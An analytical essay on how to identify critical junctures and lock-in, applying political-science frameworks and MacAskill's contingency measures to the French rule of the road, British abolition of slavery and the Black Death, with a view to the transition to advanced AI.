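# What Makes a Moment in the AI Transition a Critical Juncture for Lock-In

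## What a critical juncture is and how to test for one

A critical juncture is, roughly, a short period in which the usual constraints on change loosen, so that a few people's decisions are far more likely to settle a lasting outcome than they would be before or afterwards. Political scientists study these periods to learn when a choice made within a few years can bind people for generations. Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan brought the idea into political science in 1967, when they traced the party systems of Western Europe to three "crucial junctures" in each nation's history. Others have since applied it to labour unions, welfare states, legal systems and the borders of new countries.

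Writers on advanced AI (AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people do, including research) care about critical junctures because they worry about lock-in, a state in which an arrangement has become nearly impossible to undo for a very long time. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AI could compress so much technical and social change into years or decades that society would pass "quite suddenly" from an open future to a largely settled one. He may be right, but people call many moments critical, a problem political scientists faced long before the debate about AI. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) complained that most of their colleagues used the term casually, as a way to begin a story about stability, and tried to define it strictly enough that a case could fail to qualify.

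One of their examples is the side of the road on which the French drive. For some years in the late eighteenth century, it was uncertain which side carts in France should take. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794. Napoleon's conquests then spread the rule to the Low Countries, Switzerland, Germany, Poland, Russia and many parts of Spain and Italy, and the French still drive on the right today.

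### The five steps

Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier set out the standard template in 1991, in a study of how eight Latin American states first gave organised labour a legal and political place. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, describe its current form, which has five steps. The first is antecedent conditions, the existing features of the economy, society and politics that limit what can follow. The second is a cleavage (a deep social division, such as that between owners and workers) or a shock, which sets events moving. The third is the critical juncture itself, when people create new institutions or remake old ones. The fourth is the aftermath, when opponents contest the innovation and either roll it back or come to accept it. The fifth is the legacy, which is whatever survives and sustains itself long after its original cause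 has gone.

In the French case, the antecedents presumably include roads busy enough that it mattered whether everyone kept to the same side. The shock is most likely the Revolution of 1789, although Capoccia and Kelemen mention only some years of "fluidity and uncertainty". The juncture is the period that ended with the decree, the aftermath includes Napoleon's wars, and the legacy is right-hand traffic across much of the Continent.

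The template helps researchers avoid confusing the shock with the juncture, a common mistake that Collier and Munck (2017) warn against in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*. For example, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock. If a critical juncture followed, it was the changes that officials and legislators made to the US legal system. Some very large shocks lead to no juncture for the institution under study. Collier and Collier found that the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the labour politics they were explaining.

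Collier and Munck require a legacy ("no legacy, no critical juncture"). They also want evidence that the legacy descends from the juncture, since some arrangements last only because the same outside cause keeps producing them. Suppose French drivers kept right only because most people are right-handed and found that side easier. Right-hand traffic would then last as long as right-handedness did, and the decree of 1794 would not explain why it lasted.

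### A short period of unusually consequential choice

Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which there is a "substantially heightened probability" that people's choices will affect the outcome under study. "Relatively short" means short compared with the process the juncture starts, so a decade can be a juncture for an outcome observed a century later but not for one observed a year later. "Substantially heightened" means higher than both before and after the period. The later drop in probability matters most for lock-in because it implies that the choice started a path-dependent process, in which early steps make it progressively harder to switch to earlier alternatives.

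A juncture's absolute length also matters. The longer a supposed juncture lasts, the more likely it is that old constraints will return, or new ones will form, while people are still deciding. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore distrust "moments" of choice that turn out to have lasted many years, and they exclude slow causes that build up to a tipping point.

Anyone applying the definition has to name a unit of analysis, the particular institution or arrangement for which the period is said to be critical. The years around 1794 were a juncture for the rule of the road in France. The claim that they were also one for French property law or the Church needs its own evidence. Upheavals leave many institutions unchanged, and a single institution can reach a juncture while the rest of the country is calm. Anyone who calls the arrival of advanced AI a critical juncture therefore also needs to say for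 which institution or arrangement. Candidates include the ownership of the leading companies, the law on military use and the balance of power between two states, and their junctures need not begin or end at the same time.

Capoccia and Kelemen focus on the decisions of powerful people rather than the accumulation of small accidents, and the rule of the road also shows why. To illustrate path dependence, the economist W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may take either side. Once one side gets ahead by chance, because of a dog in the road or the position of a traffic light, everybody has a reason to join it. No single driver matters much. In Paris, though, somebody with authority issued a rule, and an army carried it abroad. Capoccia and Kelemen think most political junctures resemble the Paris case more than the island.

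### Near misses

Capoccia and Kelemen think it is a mistake to identify critical junctures by looking for change, as many scholars do. If several outcomes were possible, one of them was a return to the old arrangement. As an invented example, suppose that Parisians had always driven on the left, and that the authorities in 1794 seriously considered a switch but ordered everyone to stay on the left. A traveller would have noticed no change, but the choice would have been as open, and its consequences as long-lasting, as in the real case. This would be a near miss, a juncture in which major change was possible and people considered it, but the old arrangement came back. Researchers who leave out near misses study only the crises that ended in change, so they have no comparison cases to help them find what made the difference.

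The two schools disagree here. Collier and Munck's 2017 essay defines a juncture as a major episode of institutional innovation, which excludes near misses. In the 2022 volume, they also side with those who would not make contingency part of the definition. Contingency is the degree to which the outcome could have been different, given earlier conditions. Capoccia and Kelemen treat it as the defining feature of a juncture, while Collier and Munck assess it case by case, since older conditions sometimes leave the people in charge very little choice.

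For past cases, the disagreement is mostly about labels, but it has practical consequences for a process still under way. If an enduring legacy is part of the definition, nobody can identify a critical juncture until that legacy is established, which can take a long time. The political scientist Kenneth Roberts treated the Latin American market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s as a critical juncture, but Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman answered in 2017 that it was too early to say. By that standard, no decision about AI made in the 2020s could qualify much before the middle of the century. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition suits the AI transition better because it permits an earlier judgement. Researchers can examine now whether certain people have more options than they had, and whether those options are likely to close. However, they then have to forecast whether the effects will last, and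 they may be wrong.

### What opens a juncture and what decides it

Hillel Soifer's *What is a Critical Juncture?* (2009) distinguishes permissive conditions from productive ones. A permissive condition loosens the normal constraints, and the juncture closes when that loosening ends. A productive condition determines the outcome while the constraints are loose. In France, the permissive condition was whatever unsettled the old habits of the road, which made a new rule possible without favouring the right or the left. The productive condition was the decision of the Paris authorities, together with whatever inclined them to choose the right. A decree might have failed against settled custom if there had been no uncertainty, and without a decree the confusion could have continued or ended as it does on Arthur's island.

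*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* later applies the same idea to single events. It distinguishes an event's permissive role, which is to allow an outcome, from its productive role, which is to bring the outcome about.

Popular claims about AI often cover only the permissive conditions. Fast-moving technology, alarmed governments and outdated rules are all reasons to think that something could change, but they do not indicate what will determine the direction of that change.

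Soifer allows the productive condition to be something other than a free decision. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, a later handbook chapter, notes that Soifer's published version of 2012 is "agnostic" on how much choice matters compared with structure. Other scholars go further and look for critical antecedents, older differences between places that combine with a common shock to produce different results. Capoccia replies that favourable background conditions often go unused for decades. Demands for parliamentary reform in Britain dated from the mid-eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in good ones. Yet Thomas Ertman attributes the reforms of 1827 to 1835, and the Reform Act of 1832 in particular, to a series of political decisions made at the time rather than to a long build-up of pressure.

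### How critical was it?

Two historians may each have a good case that a different moment was the decisive one. To compare such claims, Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures. The probability jump has two parts: how much the probability of the outcome rose through the juncture, and how close to certainty it stood at the end. Temporal leverage is the length of the juncture's effect divided by the length of the juncture. They combine the two in a score:

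criticalness = (P₂ − P₁) ÷ (1 − ln P₂) × ln (T₂ ÷ T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome immediately before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture. T₂ is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome or, for an arrangement that persists, how long the arrangement lasts. ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, a 4-year juncture might raise the probability of some arrangement from 0.1 to 0.9 and have an effect lasting 100 years. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.105, so the divisor is 1.105, and the first term is the rise of 0.8 divided by 1.105, or about 0.72. The temporal leverage is 100 ÷ 4 = 25, whose natural logarithm is about 3.22. Multiplying 0.72 by 3.22 gives about 2.3. The number means little alone, so here it is beside some variations.

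| Probability before and after | Length of juncture | Length of effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 4 years | 100 years | 2.33 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 40 years | 100 years | 0.66 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 4 years | 100 years | 0.29 |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 4 years | 100 years | 0.15 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 4 years | 1,000,000 years | 9.00 |

An effect that lasts exactly as long as the juncture scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A shorter effect has a negative score, which means the period was not a critical juncture for that outcome. The formula also accounts for near misses, because P₁ is the lowest probability. If the old rule of the road had a probability of 0.95 before a crisis, 0.5 at its height and 0.95 again at the end, a before-and-after comparison would show no change, but the formula would include the rise of 0.45 from the lowest point.

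Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to make explicit what people already argue about when they defend rival turning points, and it should be used only for that. They do not want historians to calculate scores. Nobody can say whether the probability of right-hand traffic in France was 0.4 or 0.6 in 1793.

Their two historical examples show how to apply the measures. The first draws on Henry Ashby Turner's history of January 1933. About a dozen men in the German political establishment had decisions to make in the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor. Turner thinks a return to full democracy was already out of reach. A military regime was still possible, however, and he concludes from the documents that these men were free to choose. One month set the course for a regime that lasted twelve years, which gives a temporal leverage of 144.

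The second comes from the European Union, whose treaties gradually turned into something like a constitution. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, in force from 1958, allowed national courts to refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. It gave the Court a stream of cases, national judges the Court's support, and litigants leverage in domestic disputes, so each group's use of the procedure encouraged the others. Capoccia and Kelemen count the adoption of Article 177 as a critical juncture, but they doubt that the more famous rulings of 1963 and 1964 were critical junctures too. Those rulings established that European law creates rights for individuals and overrides conflicting national law. The later legal order needed both doctrines, but that does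 not show that the outcome was in doubt when the Court announced them. The judges had a steady interest in announcing them and plenty of cases in which to do it, so if they had not acted in 1963 they might well have acted later, and the doctrines were not accepted everywhere until 1979.

### Hot glass

MacAskill came to similar questions from moral philosophy, asking which present actions do most for the long-term future. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he compares history to molten glass. People can still blow society into many shapes, but at some point it may cool and set. He is describing plasticity, or how far people can change an arrangement with the effort they can muster at the time. He thinks history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

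He judges how much an event matters by three factors, which *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines formally. For a feature of the world that an event affects, persistence is how long the feature lasts, given the event. Contingency is the share of that time due to the event. Significance is the average value, good or bad, that the feature adds per unit of that extra time. The product of the three is the difference the event makes to the value of the world.

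In their example, a feature contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods if present. The event makes it present in all four periods instead of only the second and third. Persistence is then 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and the 8 that the event adds. The product of the three is 9, which equals the total value the event adds (1 + 8).

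The same procedure applies to the decree of 1794, whose keep-right rule has lasted about 232 years. If the French would have settled on the right by 1814 anyway, only 20 of those years are due to the decree, and its contingency is about 0.09. Capoccia and Kelemen would reach the same verdict, because in that case keep-right was already likely before the decree, which raised its probability only slightly. On both accounts, a lasting result does not make an event important if the result would have come about anyway.

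The two approaches differ over small chances of very long effects. MacAskill and colleagues allow for uncertainty by using expected values, which weight each result by its probability. An event that raises the probability of a million-year arrangement from 0.10 to 0.11 over 4 years adds 10,000 expected years, against 80 for the juncture in the worked calculation, which also took 4 years. On Capoccia and Kelemen's formula, the same event scores 0.04 against 2.33. Both results are valid because the measures serve different purposes. Capoccia and Kelemen are looking for the moment that best explains an outcome, and they took the logarithm of time so that the remote past would not always score highest. MacAskill wants to know where effort would do most good, and for that purpose a small change in the probability of something nearly permanent can be worth more than a large change in the probability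 of something that lasts a century. Someone arguing that an AI decision is "critical" can switch from one sense to the other without anyone noticing.

MacAskill also applies the idea more broadly, to civilisation as a whole. Political scientists describe long periods of stability between junctures in individual institutions, and their account allows for another juncture later. MacAskill compares society to glass, which does not soften again by itself once it has set. Crooked Timber lists this move from plasticity to rigidity as one of three contentious claims in his book, along with the claims that society is plastic now and that people can shape its future values. The pattern is close to ordinary path dependence when applied to one institution, but applying it to civilisation amounts to predicting a last juncture. The historical cases cannot establish that prediction, since each of them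 left room for later junctures.

In his 2025 essay, MacAskill favours a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This resembles a probability jump. But lock-in can happen without a critical juncture, because uncertainty can fall when nobody had a choice, as when a slow process runs to its end.

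### Six questions for any case

The definitions reduce to six questions, and a claim that a moment is a critical juncture can fail any of them. If it fails the first, there is nothing yet to assess. If it fails the fourth, the event was not a juncture, though it may have been dramatic and even necessary. If it fails only the last, it may describe a real opening whose result the next generation will undo.

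1. Which unit? The answer should be an institution or arrangement specific enough that one could tell if it had changed. In the French case it is the side of the road on which traffic moves.
2. What opened it? This is the permissive condition, with a rough date for the loosening and, if it has ended, for the closing. In France, something had unsettled the habits of the road by the early 1790s.
3. What decided it? Here one looks for the productive condition, such as the order that Paris issued in 1794.
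4. Could it have gone otherwise? Capoccia asks for options that were historically available, "not simply hypothetically possible", and for how close people came to taking them. Keeping left was plainly feasible. Whether the Paris authorities nearly chose it is a matter for the archives.
5. Who had leverage? Leverage is how much lasting effect one actor's choice has. The officials behind the decree had a great deal, Napoleon had more, and an individual carter had almost none.
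6. What would hold the result in place? The usual answer is some process by which the arrangement produces the conditions for its own continuation. Once nearly everyone keeps right, a driver who prefers the left has an excellent reason to keep right as well.

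## The abolition of British slavery: how to judge whether an outcome could have been different

At the start of the nineteenth century, Britain was the leading slave-trading power in the Atlantic. Parliament banned British subjects from the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free the slaves in most of the empire. Slavery is now illegal in every country, and many people assume that it was bound to end, with or without the campaigners who opposed it.

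MacAskill disagrees. In *What We Owe the Future* he uses abolition to show how much a society's values can depend on what a few people do. A scholarly review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, summarizes his claim as saying that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. He is more cautious in remarks quoted in Just Impact's *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, where he says that abolition "at least arguably, was significantly contingent". The cautious version is consistent with very different histories. Without the abolitionists, slavery might have ended in 1900 instead of 1833, or it might still be legal now.

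### How the campaign began

HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) traces MacAskill's conclusion largely to *Moral Capital* (2006), by the Columbia University historian Christopher Leslie Brown. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the book, Brown starts from the point that disliking something doesn't always lead people to act on it. People had seen for centuries that slavery was wrong. Roman lawyers thought it contrary to nature, and Spanish friars challenged the enslavement of Native Americans in the sixteenth century. But these critics objected to particular practices in particular places, and nobody organised to end slavery everywhere. Brown asks why a group in Britain began to organise against the slave trade in the late 1780s.

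He finds most of the answer in the American Revolution. Until then, slavery had benefited nearly everyone in the British Empire except the slaves, and few people with power had a reason to bring it up. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters for slavery. Neither side did much about it, but both had now publicly treated slavery as shameful. When Britain lost the war, part of its elite began to ask what had gone wrong with the empire, and opposing the slave trade became a way to show virtue.

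Brown thinks that the Revolution made an antislavery movement possible but did not cause it. In Soifer's terms, the Revolution was a permissive condition. The productive condition was the work of a fairly small group of Quakers and Anglican evangelicals, and above all of Thomas Clarkson, who was about 27 when the campaigners founded their society in 1787. Brown considers him the first person to think there should be a national public campaign against the slave trade, and he worked on little else until 1807.

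The campaigners lost for most of the next fifty years, and their victories came largely from political changes unrelated to slavery. The ministry that followed the death of the prime minister, William Pitt, in 1806 lasted only about a year, but several of its members had long favoured abolishing the slave trade, and abolition was one of the few things they could get done together. The Reform Act of 1832 then produced a Parliament much less friendly to the slaveholders. A year later it freed the slaves and paid their owners a great deal of money.

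Brown places most of the luck in abolition at an earlier stage. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the unlikely step was the development of a movement in the first place. Once it existed, some law against the trade or against slavery became "far more likely", because the campaigners could keep trying. To use invented numbers, a campaign with a one-in-ten chance of success each year has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once in twenty years. So if Pitt had lived, abolition would probably only have been delayed.

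On this account, the votes of 1807 and 1833, like the European Court's rulings of 1963 and 1964, mattered a great deal but were likely to come sooner or later. The 1780s are a better candidate for the critical juncture when the unit of analysis is organised opposition to slavery in Britain.

Brown describes the odds differently in two interviews. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" given where the world had been in the eighteenth. In the other interview, he denies that abolition was inevitable but adds that he is "not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent". Anyone who cites him for a strong claim of contingency should consider both remarks.

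Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral reformers and neglects revolution, war and the payments that bought off slaveowners. The objection is partly about fairness to the enslaved, but it also matters for judging whether slavery could have lasted. In a revolt that began in 1791, the slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas without needing a British campaign. If slavery could end in more than one way, it might have ended even without the British campaigners.

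### Was slavery ending anyway?

The best-known case against contingency is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery helped to pay for the Industrial Revolution, and that British industrialists turned against slavery once it no longer served their interests. He thought the sugar islands were by then in decline, so abolition ended a business that was already failing.

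Seymour Drescher answered him in *Econocide* (1977) with figures for trade and production. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, draw on Drescher and other historians to describe the business that Parliament attacked. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic. British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07. The decline came after abolition, when British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter over thirty-five years while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

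These figures are strong evidence against the claim that Parliament abolished a failing trade. Kaufmann and Pape call the decline thesis discredited, and Brown says that most specialists no longer accept its crudest form. But historians still offer economic explanations. Among the lecturers who answered History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin pointed to economic factors and Gelien Matthews to the revolts of the enslaved.

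Kaufmann and Pape also estimate that opposing the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that some 5,000 Britons died in the effort. Only 0.05 per cent of national income went on ships, diplomacy and courts, and another 0.09 went to slaveholders. Nearly all the rest was business that Britain gave up. The largest items were the slave trade itself (0.55) and exports to the British West Indies (0.54). The items in their table add up to 1.95 per cent, but the printed total is 1.78. The difference equals the item for lost exports to West Africa, which they may have left out of the total to avoid counting the same goods twice.

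Any estimate of lost business assumes that the trade and the plantations would have gone on prospering without abolition. Williams denied this, so the 1.8 per cent cannot be used as independent evidence against him. The naval patrols off West Africa are better evidence about motives, because the government clearly did pay for them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study in which Gwee and Tan examined the votes on whether to end the patrols and found that support for them came mainly from principled opposition to the slave trade.

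Other accounts do not depend on a decline in the sugar islands. In one, free labour would have displaced slave labour because it is more efficient. Abolitionists made this argument, and planters replied that nobody would do the work. Brown thinks the planters "turned out to be largely right". He also knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. Machines might later have reduced the need for field hands, but owners had also used slaves as household servants, soldiers and officials, and had exploited them sexually. They would still have wanted slaves for those purposes.

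A more popular idea is that people become less cruel as they grow richer and better educated. Brown gives this no weight, because the richest countries in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and so was Rome. His examples show that wealth alone is not enough to turn a society against slavery. They are weaker evidence about mass schooling and a wide franchise, which neither society had. Brown concedes that the best version of the argument is that democracy gave a say to people who were rich enough to take part in politics but too poor to own slaves. He finds this version crude, but it is a reason to expect that pressure on slavery in Britain would have grown even without the campaign of the 1780s.

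Kaufmann and Pape find that persuasion across borders played almost no part in abolition. The Protestant Dissenters at the core of the movement wanted to root out corruption in English life, which they believed included the slave trade. Parliament acted when the balance of parties gave politicians a reason to deal with the Dissenters, not simply because humane ideas had spread.

### Changing one event

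Historians long dismissed counterfactuals as a parlour game. The political scientists James Fearon, Richard Ned Lebow, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin argued in the 1990s and 2000s that nobody can avoid them, because calling something a cause implies what would have happened without it. They therefore looked for rules for telling useful counterfactuals from fanciful ones. Lebow was especially worried about hindsight, which makes whatever happened look inevitable.

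Brown offers a good test case for the rules. He asks what would have happened if Thomas Clarkson had died of smallpox at age six, in about 1766.

Under the **minimal-rewrite** criterion, the imagined history should differ from the real one as little as possible. Clarkson's death in childhood meets this criterion, because smallpox killed many children and nothing else about Britain in 1766 has to be different. Removing the American Revolution would be a far larger change, because one would have to explain how Britain and the colonies settled their quarrel over who governed whom. When the altered event is a political decision, Capoccia and Kelemen recommend a stricter version that considers only options the people in charge had, discussed and narrowly rejected.

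**Cotenability** is the philosophers' term for the requirement that everything in an imagined history can be true together. Suppose someone imagines that Clarkson died as a child in 1766, and that the English Quakers then lost heart and no campaign began. This history includes a second, unstated change, because the Quakers had their own reasons to act and Clarkson's death would not have removed them.

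A scenario without the American Revolution is even harder to defend. If London had kept its American colonies and gradually regulated slavery there, the reform would probably have set off the revolution that the scenario leaves out. Colonists rebelled over the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea, and as Brown points out, they would hardly have let London tell them how to treat their slaves.

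**Consistency with theory and evidence.** Each link between the altered event and the outcome should follow from something we have independent reason to believe. Here, the link is that widespread dislike of slavery would not have produced a national campaign without an unusually driven organiser. Brown supports this by pointing to the long period in which many people disliked slavery and did nothing.

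Other countries offer a further check, because what might have happened in Britain may actually have happened elsewhere. Portugal, France and the Netherlands shared much of Britain's religion and commerce, but Brown thinks none of them would have developed a movement against its slave trade without British pressure. The comparison is imperfect, since Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain's direct efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the slave trade but attribute the rest to independent French and American decisions.

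**Would history have returned to the same path?** Lebow and Tetlock call this a second-order counterfactual. Even if Clarkson's death had prevented the campaign of 1787, someone else might have started one in 1795 or 1820. Brown thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but that it would have looked different. He says that after the Revolution, nobody could have gone back to treating slavery as a fact of life for which no one was responsible. His account implies that losing Clarkson would mainly have changed the timing and form of abolition.

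Getting from there to a world that still has legal slavery takes a much larger change. Britain was the strongest power of the nineteenth century, and it spent decades bribing and coercing other states to give up the slave trade. If no abolition movement had formed in Britain for generations, that pressure would have been missing, and Brown thinks slavery could then have lasted "well into the 20th century". He goes no further than this claim about delay in either interview. MacAskill makes the stronger suggestion that slavery might never have ended, which requires some reason why every later opportunity to abolish it would have failed.

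Evidence for that is bound to be thin, since 1766 was about 260 years ago. Capoccia and Kelemen warn against counterfactuals in which the result comes very long after the altered event, because too many other things would have changed along the way.

### Grading the event

The rules help to reject bad stories, but they do not measure how important an event was. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, Laura García-Montoya and James Mahoney propose a way to grade importance by imagining many possible versions of the same case. An event's contingency is the share of versions in which it does not occur. Its degree of necessity is how often the outcome fails to occur without it, and its degree of sufficiency is how often the outcome occurs with it. To count as critical, an event must be contingent, and it must score well above 50 per cent for either necessity or sufficiency and well above zero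 for both.

Nobody can observe possible cases, so García-Montoya and Mahoney suggest looking for the closest exception. To test whether the campaign was necessary, one looks for the most realistic history in which no campaign forms but slavery still ends when it did, perhaps because slaves across the British West Indies repeat the Haitian Revolution. To test whether it was sufficient, one looks for the most realistic history in which the campaign forms but slavery survives, perhaps because the Reform Act fails in 1832 and the slaveholders keep their allies in Parliament. The further such a history has to depart from real events, the higher the campaign's grade for necessity or sufficiency.

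Some scholars think it makes no sense to give odds for something that has already happened. Mahoney wrote in 2008 that the real probability of a past outcome is either 1 or 0. Dunning (2017) replies in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures* that people judge such odds all the time. Commanders who review a successful mission, for example, still want to know whether it was likely to fail.

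Every number in the following example is invented. The example uses 100 possible histories that all begin in 1783, at the end of the American Revolutionary War. The event is the founding of a national campaign in the 1780s, and the outcome is the end of slavery in the British Empire by 1850.

- The campaign forms in 30 of the histories, and slavery ends by 1850 in 24 of those.
- It does not form in the other 70, and slavery ends by 1850 in 14 of those.

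The campaign is absent from 70 of the 100 histories, so its contingency is 70 per cent. Slavery survives past 1850 in 56 of those 70, which makes the campaign 80 per cent necessary for abolition by that date. It is also 80 per cent sufficient, because slavery is abolished by 1850 in 24 of the 30 histories with a campaign. The campaign therefore easily qualifies as a critical event for abolition by 1850.

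A success rate of 24 in 30 may be reasonable even for a campaign that did win, because several things had to go right. Dunning repeats a warning from the sociologist Stanley Lieberson about such sequences. If a path has three steps, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance of completing all three is only about 0.5. Persistence helps because it gives campaigners many attempts at the same step, but they still have to complete the steps in sequence.

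The probability that slavery is still legal after 1850 depends on how likely it is to end later, given that it has survived so far. The table shows results under three assumptions about that likelihood. Each cell gives the probability that slavery is still legal, first without the campaign and then with it.

| Chance that slavery ends in each half-century after 1850 | Still legal in 1850 | Still legal in 2000 | Legal for ever |
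|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.03 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.1 every time | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.15 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.1 at first, then half as much each time | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.65 / 0.16 |

In the top row, slavery has an even chance of surviving each of the three half-centuries between 1850 and 2000, so 0.80 becomes 0.80 × 0.5³, or 0.10. The campaign was 80 per cent necessary for abolition by 1850 but only 10 per cent necessary for abolition by 2000. It made little difference to whether slavery exists today, though it mattered enormously to the people who would otherwise have lived as slaves.

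The middle row describes something like Brown's view, with slavery lasting well into the twentieth century. Slavery still ends eventually in this row, because any fixed chance of change, however small, adds up to certainty over a long enough time. The bottom row shows what this report calls lock-in. It is the only row in which slavery can last for ever, because each generation finds it harder to abolish than the last one did.

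All three rows are the same for 1850, so historians could settle every question about Clarkson, Pitt and the price of sugar and still not know which row is right. MacAskill's cautious claim, that abolition was significantly contingent, fits any of the rows if it refers to the nineteenth century. His bolder suggestion, that slavery might never have ended, needs something like the bottom row to be true. The evidence from Britain supports the cautious claim fairly well. To support the bolder one, it would have to show that slavery was becoming steadily harder to attack, but the long record of revolts and the decisions made in France and the United States suggest otherwise.

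### Judging a choice before its results are in

The people who voted to abolish the slave trade in 1807 misjudged what would follow. The government expected other countries to follow quickly, and many abolitionists expected slavery itself to dwindle once the supply of new captives stopped, but neither happened. Slavers switched flags, and traders shipped an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. In *Bonds of freedom*, Richards (2025) estimates that about three million people were trafficked after the Act, almost a quarter of the transatlantic trade. An observer in 1840 could reasonably have concluded that the Act had achieved very little. But Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850 and Cuba in 1867, both under British coercion.

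Early results are therefore weak evidence about how much a choice will matter, in either direction. A careful observer in 1787 had some better evidence. They could have seen that the new committee, unlike a single vote, could try again after a defeat, and asked whether anyone else was likely to take up its work if it broke up. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, suggests a related test. If independent movements were emerging on moral issues close to abolition, they may all have had a common cause, and abolition would have depended less on one group of campaigners. If most of those movements failed, the abolitionists may have been lucky. The test needs care because later movements often learn from earlier ones. Brown thinks the women's rights movement of the nineteenth century grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, so it cannot count as an independent case.

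The rows of the table differ in how easily later generations could still change course, which is the hardest thing to judge in advance. Brown doubts that historians are especially good at prediction, but their methods at least show where to look. One can ask who would defend the arrangement, what they could do to their opponents, and whether their position was getting stronger. In 1787 the slaveholders had great wealth, skilful friends in Parliament and the law of property on their side, but they could not stop their opponents in Britain from trying again after each defeat.

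## The Black Death: why the same shock led to different outcomes

Between 1347 and 1351, plague killed perhaps 30 to 50 per cent of the people of Europe. Over the next 250 years, peasants in most of Western Europe became free tenants or wage workers. East of the River Elbe, lords turned peasants into serfs, who owed unpaid labour and could not move away without permission. Historians can compare real cases here, because the same disease reached many regions that then developed differently. To judge whether British slavery could have lasted, they have to imagine a Britain without its campaigners.

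Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson made the comparison famous in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). Nagar and Eaves (2026) use it in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* as a textbook example of a critical juncture, and they expect AI to be another. In both works, the critical juncture is the plague itself. On Collier and Munck's template, the plague was instead the shock, and the juncture was the period in which lords and peasants settled new terms. The unit of analysis is the legal bond between a peasant and a lord.

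### Acemoglu and Robinson's account

In the 1340s, peasants in both western and eastern Europe farmed land that belonged to a lord, and in return owed him rent, fees and unpaid work in his fields. Then plague killed so many of them that farms stood empty and the survivors could ask for better terms. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of a manor belonging to Eynsham Abbey in Oxfordshire, where barely two tenants remained. They said they would leave unless the abbot made a new agreement with them, and he agreed.

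Eastern lords faced the same labour shortage and eventually responded with force. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to modest differences that existed before the plague. Eastern lords had larger, more compact estates and were somewhat better organised, and eastern towns were fewer and smaller. These differences had little effect on daily life in 1346, but they helped determine whether lords or peasants prevailed once labour became scarce.

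The gap then widened by itself. Free western peasants could move to towns, and growing towns gave the next generation somewhere to go. In the east, bans on movement kept towns small, which left serfs with fewer places to flee and made the bans easier to enforce.

### English lords did try to hold wages down

Western rulers also tried to cap pay, although Nagar and Eaves write that eastern lords used their power to do so "while Western lords did not". In June 1349, with the plague still spreading, Edward III of England issued the Ordinance of Labourers. It required healthy people under 60 with no land or trade to live on to work for anyone who asked, at the wages customary in 1346. In 1351 Parliament followed it with the Statute of Labourers, which fixed rates for particular jobs and had justices punish workers who took more. France and Castile made wage laws in the same year. Acemoglu and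 Robinson describe the English statute in their book, so the mistake comes from Nagar and Eaves's retelling.

The English laws may have worked for a while. Prices rose along with pay, and what a labourer's wage could buy did not climb steeply until the 1370s. Historians disagree about how much of that delay the statute caused.

The wage law was weak because each employer wanted the others to obey it but had reason to break it himself. A lord who refused to pay an extra penny a day in August could lose his harvest, while most of the benefit of his refusal went to his neighbours. Many lords therefore paid more than the legal rate or added food to it. Workers could also leave, and a lord with vacant holdings had little reason to ask where a new tenant had come from.

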